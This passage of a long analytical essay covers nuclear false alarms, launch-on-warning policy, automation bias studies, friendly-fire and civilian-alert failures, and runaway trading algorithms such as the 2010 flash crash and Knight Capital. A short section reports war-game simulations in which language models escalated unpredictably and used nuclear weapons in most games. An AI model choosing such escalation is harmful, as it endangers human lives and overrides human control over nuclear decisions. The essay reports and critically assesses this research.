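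Russia now openly claims the same option. The doctrine it published in 2020 allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. In 2024 the government widened this to cover a massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that Russia may still prefer to wait for detonations before retaliating. Blair believed the Soviet Union had adopted launch on warning decades earlier, but Podvig disputes this.

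Estimates of how many weapons would survive an attack strengthen the case for waiting. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Falcone and colleagues cite Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulations in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty and no longer worth hitting.

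These figures are more reassuring about the missiles' survival than about the president's. Surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch, so a policy of waiting still needs some form of predelegation or a command system that can survive a direct hit.

Falcone and colleagues favour a compromise that James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former head of NORAD, calls "decide under attack". After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike, which he would cancel if the warning proved false. If the attack was real and killed him, the forces could still carry out his order.

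| Policy | If the alarm is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | The president may start a war and cannot recall the missiles | The missiles leave before the warheads land |
| Wait for detonations | Nothing explodes, so nobody launches | The country loses some of its missiles and perhaps its president before it responds |
| Order a delayed strike | The president has time to cancel | The order outlives the president |

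Falcone and colleagues are especially worried about spoofing, in which an attacker plants false data in a warning system. A major nuclear power might use it to hide real missiles, while a smaller state or a terrorist group might fake a missile attack to provoke a war between others. They also expect machine learning to make errors harder to spot. Real attacks are so rare that engineers must train the software largely on simulations, and operators may see only its output, not the raw radar data. A delay gives people time to discover either kind of deception.

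The proposal's supporters acknowledge that an attacker might fake a warning convincing enough to produce a delayed order, then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. Falcone and colleagues reply that a false warning would involve no explosions, so other ways of reaching the crews should still work. That is plausible, but it depends on what the crews would do if they heard nothing. If they would launch, the delayed order is more dangerous than Perimeter, which also required evidence of nuclear explosions. Requiring crews to confirm an explosion first would remove most of the danger, but it would also bring the policy much closer to waiting for detonations.

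### What players did in a wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested how leaders would respond to a cyber threat to their nuclear command, since nobody can observe this directly. The 580 players worked in teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. The game had four versions, which varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command and whether it knew that its own command was vulnerable to such an attack.

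The researchers found that vulnerability encouraged teams to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate the response. It did not immediately push them towards nuclear first use, although many strategists had expected vulnerable teams to fire before they lost the ability to. The researchers considered delegation and automation less dangerous than the tendency of teams with a cyber weapon to trust it too much and attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

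Players in a game do not risk their own lives or their country, so the result is weak evidence of how often real leaders would choose automation. It is better evidence that threats to command systems push leaders towards automation, because the teams differed in what the researchers had told them about those systems. The same pressure led to Furtherance and Perimeter, when the threat to communications came mainly from missiles.

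### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, with no treaty or means of inspection, and it did not define "human control". A general acting on predelegated authority would satisfy the statement, and on Podvig's account, the crew in Perimeter's bunker might too.

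The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" should cover the warning system, where the false alarms began. But a person who passes on a computer's assessment without being able to check it still counts as involved.

The US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it national policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. This policy seems to rule out an automatic launch system, though it is closer to a statement of principle than a ban. It does not prohibit predelegation or launch on warning, and a later Congress can change it.

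In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control. Such resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding. A government could follow them all and still leave its president only a few minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm.

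## When people stop a false alarm and when they do not

Promises of human control depend on a person noticing when a warning system is wrong. In the nuclear alarms, people noticed. But the crew of an American cruiser in 1988, soldiers in Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and an emergency worker in Hawaii in 2018 either failed to stop a mistake or made it themselves. Comparing these cases with the nuclear alarms suggests what people need to be a useful check.

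### What the officers had

The officers who rejected nuclear alarms generally had information that the machine did not have, time to use it, authority to say that the alarm was false, and an expectation of what a real attack would look like.

Most of Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning came from outside his satellite's data, and officers in 1979 and 1980 could check the false missiles against the sensors. Someone who sees only a computer's conclusion has no outside evidence to compare it with and no sensor data to check. People also have to look at the information they have. Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital left automatic warnings of a software fault unread before the fault caused huge losses.

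Officers took roughly six to ten minutes to dismiss the false alarms of November 1979 and January 1995, but a missile launched from a submarine near the coast might have left leaders only three minutes.

Petrov and NORAD's commander had the authority to call an alarm false, but the Soviet pilot who followed the Korean airliner in September 1983 did not. According to Chatham House, he reported that the aircraft had flashing lights, but this did not concern anyone on the ground, and he received the order to fire.

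Expectations helped people recognise false alarms when the data described an implausible attack, such as five missiles, random numbers of missiles, or a strike on the United States while Khrushchev was in New York. But expectations can also do harm, because a crew that expects an attack on a certain day from a certain airfield may interpret almost anything from that airfield as the attack.

### The airliner over the Persian Gulf

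On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined a long-range radar with computers and displays that tracked many targets at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and had collected accurate data. The data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members told their captain it was descending towards the ship.

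The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. The previous year an Iraqi jet had fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. American commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. When Flight 655 took off from there, 27 minutes late, the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats.

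The first mistake concerned the airliner's transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. An operator on the Vincennes received a single reply in a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s had used, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The reply may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because he had set his equipment to query that area and it did not automatically follow the airliner. The military signal never returned, and the ship's main radar system recorded only the mode that civilian aircraft use. One officer suggested that this might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

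The sailor tracking the air picture then began reporting that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own screen would have shown a steady climb. He repeated this on the ship's internal circuit whenever he could and was reportedly yelling by the end. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject data that do not fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he had found reliable before.

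Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew about the aircraft for roughly the last four minutes. His adviser wanted to engage at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm it was a fighter. When the aircraft came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide. The large screens he was using for the gunboat battle could not show a target's altitude in real time.

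The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching, had answered no warnings and could have attacked from its true height. The timing gives Crist's view some support, since Rogers had been waiting for confirmation and decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. But by then the aircraft was reaching the point where he would have had to decide anyway.

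The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reports that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. The data were therefore good enough to avoid the mistake, at least for a crew that was not in a gun battle.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment. They write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. Crowe contradicts them in his review, where he wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type and that it left that decision to people. The crew stopped looking at the system's measurements and relied on one another's reports, rather than overruling a machine that had labelled the target an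 airliner.

More automation might have helped here. Crowe recommended examining a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This would have let Rogers check the claim at a glance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators. He and Crowe attributed the errors to people trying to protect their ship, and no one in the Navy faced disciplinary action.

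### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classifies what its radar detects. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had classified both aircraft as attacking missiles, apparently one as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

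Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. But in 30 days Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries operating, the system could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Even at a rate of one fatal misidentification per million observations, three million observations would produce about three.

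Patriot crews also had little information to help them catch errors. The electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars and headquarters were so weak that a battery could be, in the board's words, "very much alone". Aviation Week reported that Central Command blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" under the existing rules.

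In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked why the batteries were shooting at aircraft at all. American and British forces controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it had to be theirs. Petrov used the same kind of reasoning, which does not depend on a sensor. It does not fully solve the crews' problem, because they believed they were facing missiles, not aircraft. Coyle's point is a better argument for stricter rules on when a battery may fire than for blaming the soldiers on duty.

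The automation also worked well at its main task. The Defense Science Board judged that eight of the nine missiles were successfully intercepted and that the ninth probably was. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and improving communications and identification. Those other improvements are essential because an operator who sees only the computer's wrong classification has no additional reason to hold fire.

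The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The American defence think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Removing the machine would not have removed the danger. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

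On the morning of 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency sent an alert to phones across the state warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. According to a later investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American emergency alerts, a supervisor had started an unannounced drill at the change of shift by playing a recorded message over the telephone. The recording opened and closed with the word "exercise", but it also contained the phrase "this is not a drill". Other staff understood that it was a drill, but the employee said he had believed the attack was real. He confirmed the alert when the software prompted him to.

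The software asked for human confirmation, but from the same person who had misunderstood the message. A colleague would have been a better check, because the others in the room knew something he did not.

The governor learned within a few minutes that the alarm was false, and the agency soon stopped the system from sending the alert to more phones, but this did not help people who had already received it. The agency had not prepared a correction and had to work out how to send one, so 38 minutes passed before a second message reached people's phones. As in June 1980, the staff had a procedure for raising an alarm but little guidance for ending one. The agency later required two people to send an alert and prepared a message for withdrawing a false one.

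### Experiments on automation bias

These cases cannot show how often people accept a wrong answer from a machine, because nobody records the days when nothing notable happens. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

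After each answer, most participants received a suggestion from an adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and in some rounds they gave none.

Horowitz and Kahn found that how often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. They combined knowledge of AI, experience with it and general familiarity into one index. They estimated that the chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. The researchers think people with a little knowledge overestimate what AI can do, while people with more also understand its limits.

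Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Much of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. The curve therefore shows how willing people were to follow advice, which is not quite the same as automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

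| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 52% | 77% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| 95% confidence interval | 15.0–21.3% | 4.4–12.1% |

The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice. They also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, whereas this made almost no difference to the civilians. It is encouraging that future officers paid attention to evidence about reliability, but the experiment cannot establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The task also had only two possible answers, and the civilians'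 practice score was close to what guessing would produce, so they gave up little by deferring to the machine.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure seems unreliable. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their 1,592 civilian rounds almost exactly match the number expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580), and the cadets' total matches in the same way. If they did count every round, many of these "rejections" came from people whose first answer was correct and who kept it after the AI gave the same answer. The rates for following wrong advice would then probably be too low, because they would include participants whose first answer was already wrong.

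Both experiments also differ from a warning centre in how often the system is wrong. The advice was wrong in about half the rounds in which participants received any, while a good warning system may work correctly for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This would mean that Petrov benefited from working with a new system that he knew produced false alarms. Making a warning system more reliable reduces the number of errors, but may also leave its operators less prepared for those that remain.

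### Language models in simulated crises

Two simulation studies bear on whether AI systems would be more restrained than people. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models run simulated countries that could negotiate, trade, arm themselves or attack. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

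These results are a good reason not to assume that a language model will be cautious, but they are much weaker evidence of how a model would behave inside a real command system. The researchers chose the scenarios and the available actions, and those choices affect how often a model picks a nuclear action. A model may also behave differently in an obvious game than it would in a real crisis. No simulation can reproduce real consequences or the many people who would be involved between a model's advice and a launch.

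The simulations also differed from Petrov's case because the models had to choose what to do in a crisis, whereas he had to judge whether there was an attack at all. A model's aggression in a war game may not predict how well it spots a faulty sensor. A more relevant experiment would give people and models the same mixture of real and false warnings, including faults that neither had seen before, and count how often each dismissed a real warning or believed a false one.

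### Checklists and unforeseen faults

Podvig concluded from the alarms of June 1980 that having a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers had clear sensor data and still took half an hour to end the first alarm. Their procedures rested on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any moment. Their checklists had no procedure for a screen that nobody trusted or could explain, and the officers apparently did not feel free to improvise one.

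Telling officers to use their judgment would not necessarily solve this, because the same assumption affects their judgment. The crew of the Vincennes misread a climbing aircraft as descending without any checklist leading them to do so. Podvig also thinks AI could make the problem worse. A polished assessment of the situation would be harder to dismiss than a row of 2s and 0s, and calling NORAD would not help if nobody there understood how the software had reached its conclusion.

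People can catch faults that no designer foresaw. The officers on duty in June 1980 noticed that the missile counts did not match, and the officer on the runway at Volk Field in 1962 stopped the fighters that a wiring fault had sent out. An engineer could now write a rule for each of these situations, but only because someone has already dealt with it. Chatham House similarly argues in its discussion of Petrov that programmers could teach a computer that five missiles are too few for a first strike, but could not cover every possible situation.

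Podvig accepts that people should stay in the loop and objects only to expecting too much of them. That seems right. The officers of 1980 were useful because they had direct lines to the sensors and time to use them. Without those, they would have been in much the same position as the Patriot crews.

### The officers nobody remembers

Petrov is famous because he was right, and an officer who dismisses a real attack is remembered very differently, if at all. On 7 December 1941 an American radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the report thought they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, the officer had a clear expectation and information that the radar did not provide, but these misled him.

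This problem is worse for nuclear alarms because every one so far has been false. In the earlier illustration, only about one alarm in 3,000 was real. An officer who called every alarm false without looking at the screen would be right 2,999 times out of 3,000, but he would be useless as a warning officer because he would miss the real attack. To know whether an officer has good judgment, we would also need to know what he would have done in a real attack, and we cannot learn that from the nuclear record.

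A decision can also turn out well because the person making it lacked information. In November 1983, Soviet forces raised their alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response, which probably prevented further escalation. According to Chatham House, a later official review found that he had acted on "instinct, not informed guidance". Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known the full scale of the Soviet alert. Although more information usually helps, in this case it might have led to a more dangerous decision.

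The harm done by wrongly doubting an alarm depends on whether there is still time to respond. If Petrov had been wrong, radar would have detected the missiles a few minutes later, and his superiors could have overruled him. The Soviet Union would have lost time, but its plan for retaliation did not depend on launching at once. Rogers had no such margin, because if the aircraft had been an attacking fighter, he might have lost his ship by waiting. It is therefore much easier to ask officers to doubt an alarm when their country can survive the mistake.

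Commands could learn more about their officers' judgment by running realistic drills that simulate both attacks and false alarms, and counting how often officers get each wrong. But the officers would have to believe the warning might be real, which is risky. A test caused the false alarm of November 1979, and a drill caused the one in Hawaii.

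## How automated trading multiplied errors

In the nuclear alarms, a person always had to act on the warning before weapons could be used. Trading firms let software act by itself, and in 2010 and 2012 programs kept trading for many minutes while the people in charge tried to work out what was wrong. In most of these failures, the programs either reacted to price falls that their own selling had helped to cause or carried out instructions nobody meant to give, rather than responding to a false report.

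### Order books and selling programs

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. If buyers want 100 shares at $10 and another 100 at $9.90, someone who sells 150 at once gets $10 for the first 100 and $9.90 for the rest. A larger sale pushes the price down further. Market makers offer both to buy and to sell, earn a small margin between the two prices and try to hold very little of what they trade. A fund with a lot to sell usually uses an algorithm that splits the order into small pieces and sends them to the exchange under rules the fund has chosen.

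The October 1987 crash was the first large case of programs selling because prices had fallen. Many pension funds had bought a strategy called portfolio insurance, which was meant to limit their losses. Suppose a fund has $100 million, never wants to fall below $80 million, and keeps three times the difference between its value and that minimum in shares. It starts with $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund is worth $94 million. Three times the new difference is only $42 million, so the program requires the fund to sell $12 million of shares.

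A fund using portfolio insurance sells stock index futures as prices fall. One fund can do this without much effect on the market, but when many do it together, their sales lower the price and trigger more sales. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%, and a presidential task force later documented heavy selling by portfolio insurers. Their programs only calculated how much to sell, and people still traded the futures on an exchange floor. Portfolio insurance does not fully explain the crash, because prices also fell steeply in countries where few funds used it.

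### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, programs were placing the orders too. On the afternoon of 6 May, American share indexes fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators investigated, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading. Their staffs' joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), begins with a large sale of E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 index that were then worth about $55,000 each.

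Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes a New York Times story that identified it as Waddell & Reed.

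The company used an algorithm that was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold few contracts at a time, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by about 3%. With too few other buyers, they began passing contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the orders waiting to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of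 the morning's level.

The algorithm counted all this reselling as volume and sold faster, although the extra volume did not mean that anyone wanted to keep the contracts. A simple model shows when such a loop becomes dangerous. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *k* more times before the minute is over. The algorithm sells *S*ₜ = 0.09 × *V*ₜ₋₁ contracts in minute *t*, where *V*ₜ₋₁ is the volume in the minute before. Volume is then *V*ₜ = 10,000 + (1 + *k*) × *S*ₜ. If volume is 10,000 before the sale starts, the algorithm sells these amounts:

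| Minute | No reselling (*k* = 0) | 5 resales (*k* = 5) | 12 resales (*k* = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,953 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 3,185 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,790 | 4,626 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 6,313 |

With no reselling, the algorithm's own trades hardly affect how fast it sells. With five resales, its sales level off at just under 2,000 a minute. With twelve, they keep growing until the order is finished. The threshold is 0.09 × (1 + *k*) = 1, or just over ten resales. The model is much simpler than the real market, and the published totals do not show how often each of the fund's contracts changed hands. But the model shows how a rule that works well on an ordinary day can become unstable when the buyers are mostly other programs. A minimum price or a fixed limit on contracts per minute would have stopped the acceleration, however often those programs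 resold the contracts.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The algorithm kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

### How the buyers left

Some individual shares had their worst falls after the futures had begun to recover. Many of the firms that normally buy from anyone who wants to sell had set their systems to pause automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Staff had to decide whether the prices were faulty data, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each firm's pause was sensible by itself, but together they removed buyers when sellers most needed them. Some firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

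Orders to sell at any price then sometimes reached stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that market makers set far from the real price because they must always quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. Many of the orders came from small investors. Some of these were stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Stop-loss orders work much like portfolio insurance and make prices fall faster for the same reason.

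Unlike a missile launch, a trade can sometimes be undone. The exchanges cancelled trades made at least 60% away from the price at 2:40. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* gives the total as 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Anyone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price could not have the sale cancelled. The possibility of cancellation had also made some firms more reluctant to buy. A firm that bought shares from one customer and sold them to another could have one trade cancelled and still be bound by the other.

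The damage was severe but confined to a small share of trades. About 2 billion shares were traded between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which ran the futures exchange, objected to the focus on one seller. It argued that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half of the fund's contracts traded while the price was rising. CME also defended the 9% target as a normal way of adapting a sale to the market.

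The figures are useful, but they do not rule out the algorithm as a cause. It based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share of current trading would drop when volume rose quickly. If volume doubled in a minute, an algorithm with a 9% target would account for only 4.5% of the new minute's volume, even though it was selling faster than before.

Total volume is also a poor comparison when fast traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold just over 80,000 contracts net, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000 net. The fund sold 35,000 contracts in that period, more than the gap of 30,000. Without the fund, buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had acted the same way. CME is right that other investors were also selling heavily, and some might have sold more if the fund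 had not sold first.

The fast traders can be defended on the ground that they traded the same way during the crash as before it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used exchange records that identify the account behind each trade. It sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and held, and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. Both during the crash and on the three days before it, these accounts bought as prices rose and sold as they fell, over periods of a few seconds. Slower market makers usually bought as prices fell, but changed their pattern in the crash. Even so, they kept most of the contracts they had bought until after the pause.

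Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the fast traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell. Because the fast programs kept to their usual small holdings, they could not absorb the sale and had to pass it on, so they could make the crash worse without malfunctioning. This finding only weakly corroborates the joint report, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same research.

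Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. When futures in Chicago become cheaper than the matching shares in New York, traders called arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the shares. This spreads the fall to New York but also gives the seller in Chicago more buyers. Menkveld (2017) argues that once arbitrage weakens, a large seller has only the local buyers left. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that prices in different markets drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. In a separate paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Their theory complements the regulators' account more than it contradicts it, because arbitrage could have carried the selling to New York early on and then failed when prices moved too fast for anyone to trust them.

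In 2015 American prosecutors and regulators named a new suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others see buyers or sellers who are not really there. The CFTC's complaint (2015) describes a program that typically placed four to six very large orders to sell E-minis at neighbouring prices. Hedgeweek, a trade publication, reports from the later court order that he modified the program's orders more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash, while only 81 contracts from those orders traded. Before he cancelled them at 2:40, the orders were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all offers to sell.

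Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also admitted manipulating E-mini prices on at least 12 days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC (2016). That is not an admission that he caused the crash. According to a second CFTC (2016) announcement, the court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book.

Sarao is unlikely to have been the main cause. He cancelled the program's orders about a minute before the steepest fall began, and removing offers to sell should, if anything, have supported the price. He also manipulated the market on at least 11 other days without a crash on that scale. His orders may still have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon and left the market weaker when the fund's algorithm sped up. The regulators' explanation remains the most convincing: a large sale under a poorly chosen rule in a market already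 short of buyers.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 had a much clearer cause. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges.

The program had once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. From then on, if Power Peg was switched on, it would keep sending orders even after the original order was complete.

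In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme aimed at small investors. The code reused a yes-or-no setting on orders, called a flag, that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if every server had the new code. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work.

On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this on to Power Peg, which kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460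 million on these positions. Other investors were also affected, because in 37 of the stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

Knight had a chance to stop this before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, its computers sent 97 automatic emails to a group of employees with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even a correct warning is easy to ignore when it looks like routine mail. Nobody used the emails to find the fault after the market opened either.

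Senior staff noticed a large position building up when trading began, in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no automatic alarm and fell behind when volume was high. Knight had also not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. A simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

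The technicians searched for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a reasonable guess, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day. But those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders with the flag activated it there as well. Disconnecting the system before diagnosing it would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that.

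Knight had made a similar mistake less than a year earlier. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend exercise, and on Monday one of its trading desks was still using that data to set real prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. As with NORAD's simulated attack in 1979, test data had reached a live system. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether another one could send bad orders for a different reason.

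Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as the first under its market access rule, which requires firms to control the risks of sending orders directly to exchanges. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given Knight a much stronger reason to add such controls.

### False news

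False information can also move prices without any fault in a trading program. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell about 1% within a few minutes, then recovered within a few more as the agency and the White House denied the story.

The false headline of 7 April 2025 had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. Share prices had been falling since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs the week before. A report that he was considering a 90-day pause spread on social media and then on television. In about ten minutes the S&P 500 went from a heavy loss to a gain of more than 3% on the day. The White House called the report false, and most of the rise disappeared about as quickly. The story was easy to believe because many investors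 were hoping for it. Two days later, Trump did announce a 90-day pause on most of the new tariffs.

It is unclear how much of either move came from automated trading. Some programs scan headlines and social media posts and trade on certain words, while others only follow prices and would have joined in once the move began. People also had time to read the news and trade, because the moves lasted minutes, so speed alone doesn't show how much each of these three groups contributed. There seems to be no reliable public estimate.

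Only the Associated Press post was a false alarm in the strict sense. The tariff headline was also false, but it reported good news. Sarao's orders gave a false picture of how much people wanted to sell, but didn't report an emergency. The crashes of 1987 and 2010 were mainly cases of feedback, because the programs were reacting to real price falls. Knight's losses came from a software fault, and its 97 emails were a true warning that nobody acted on.

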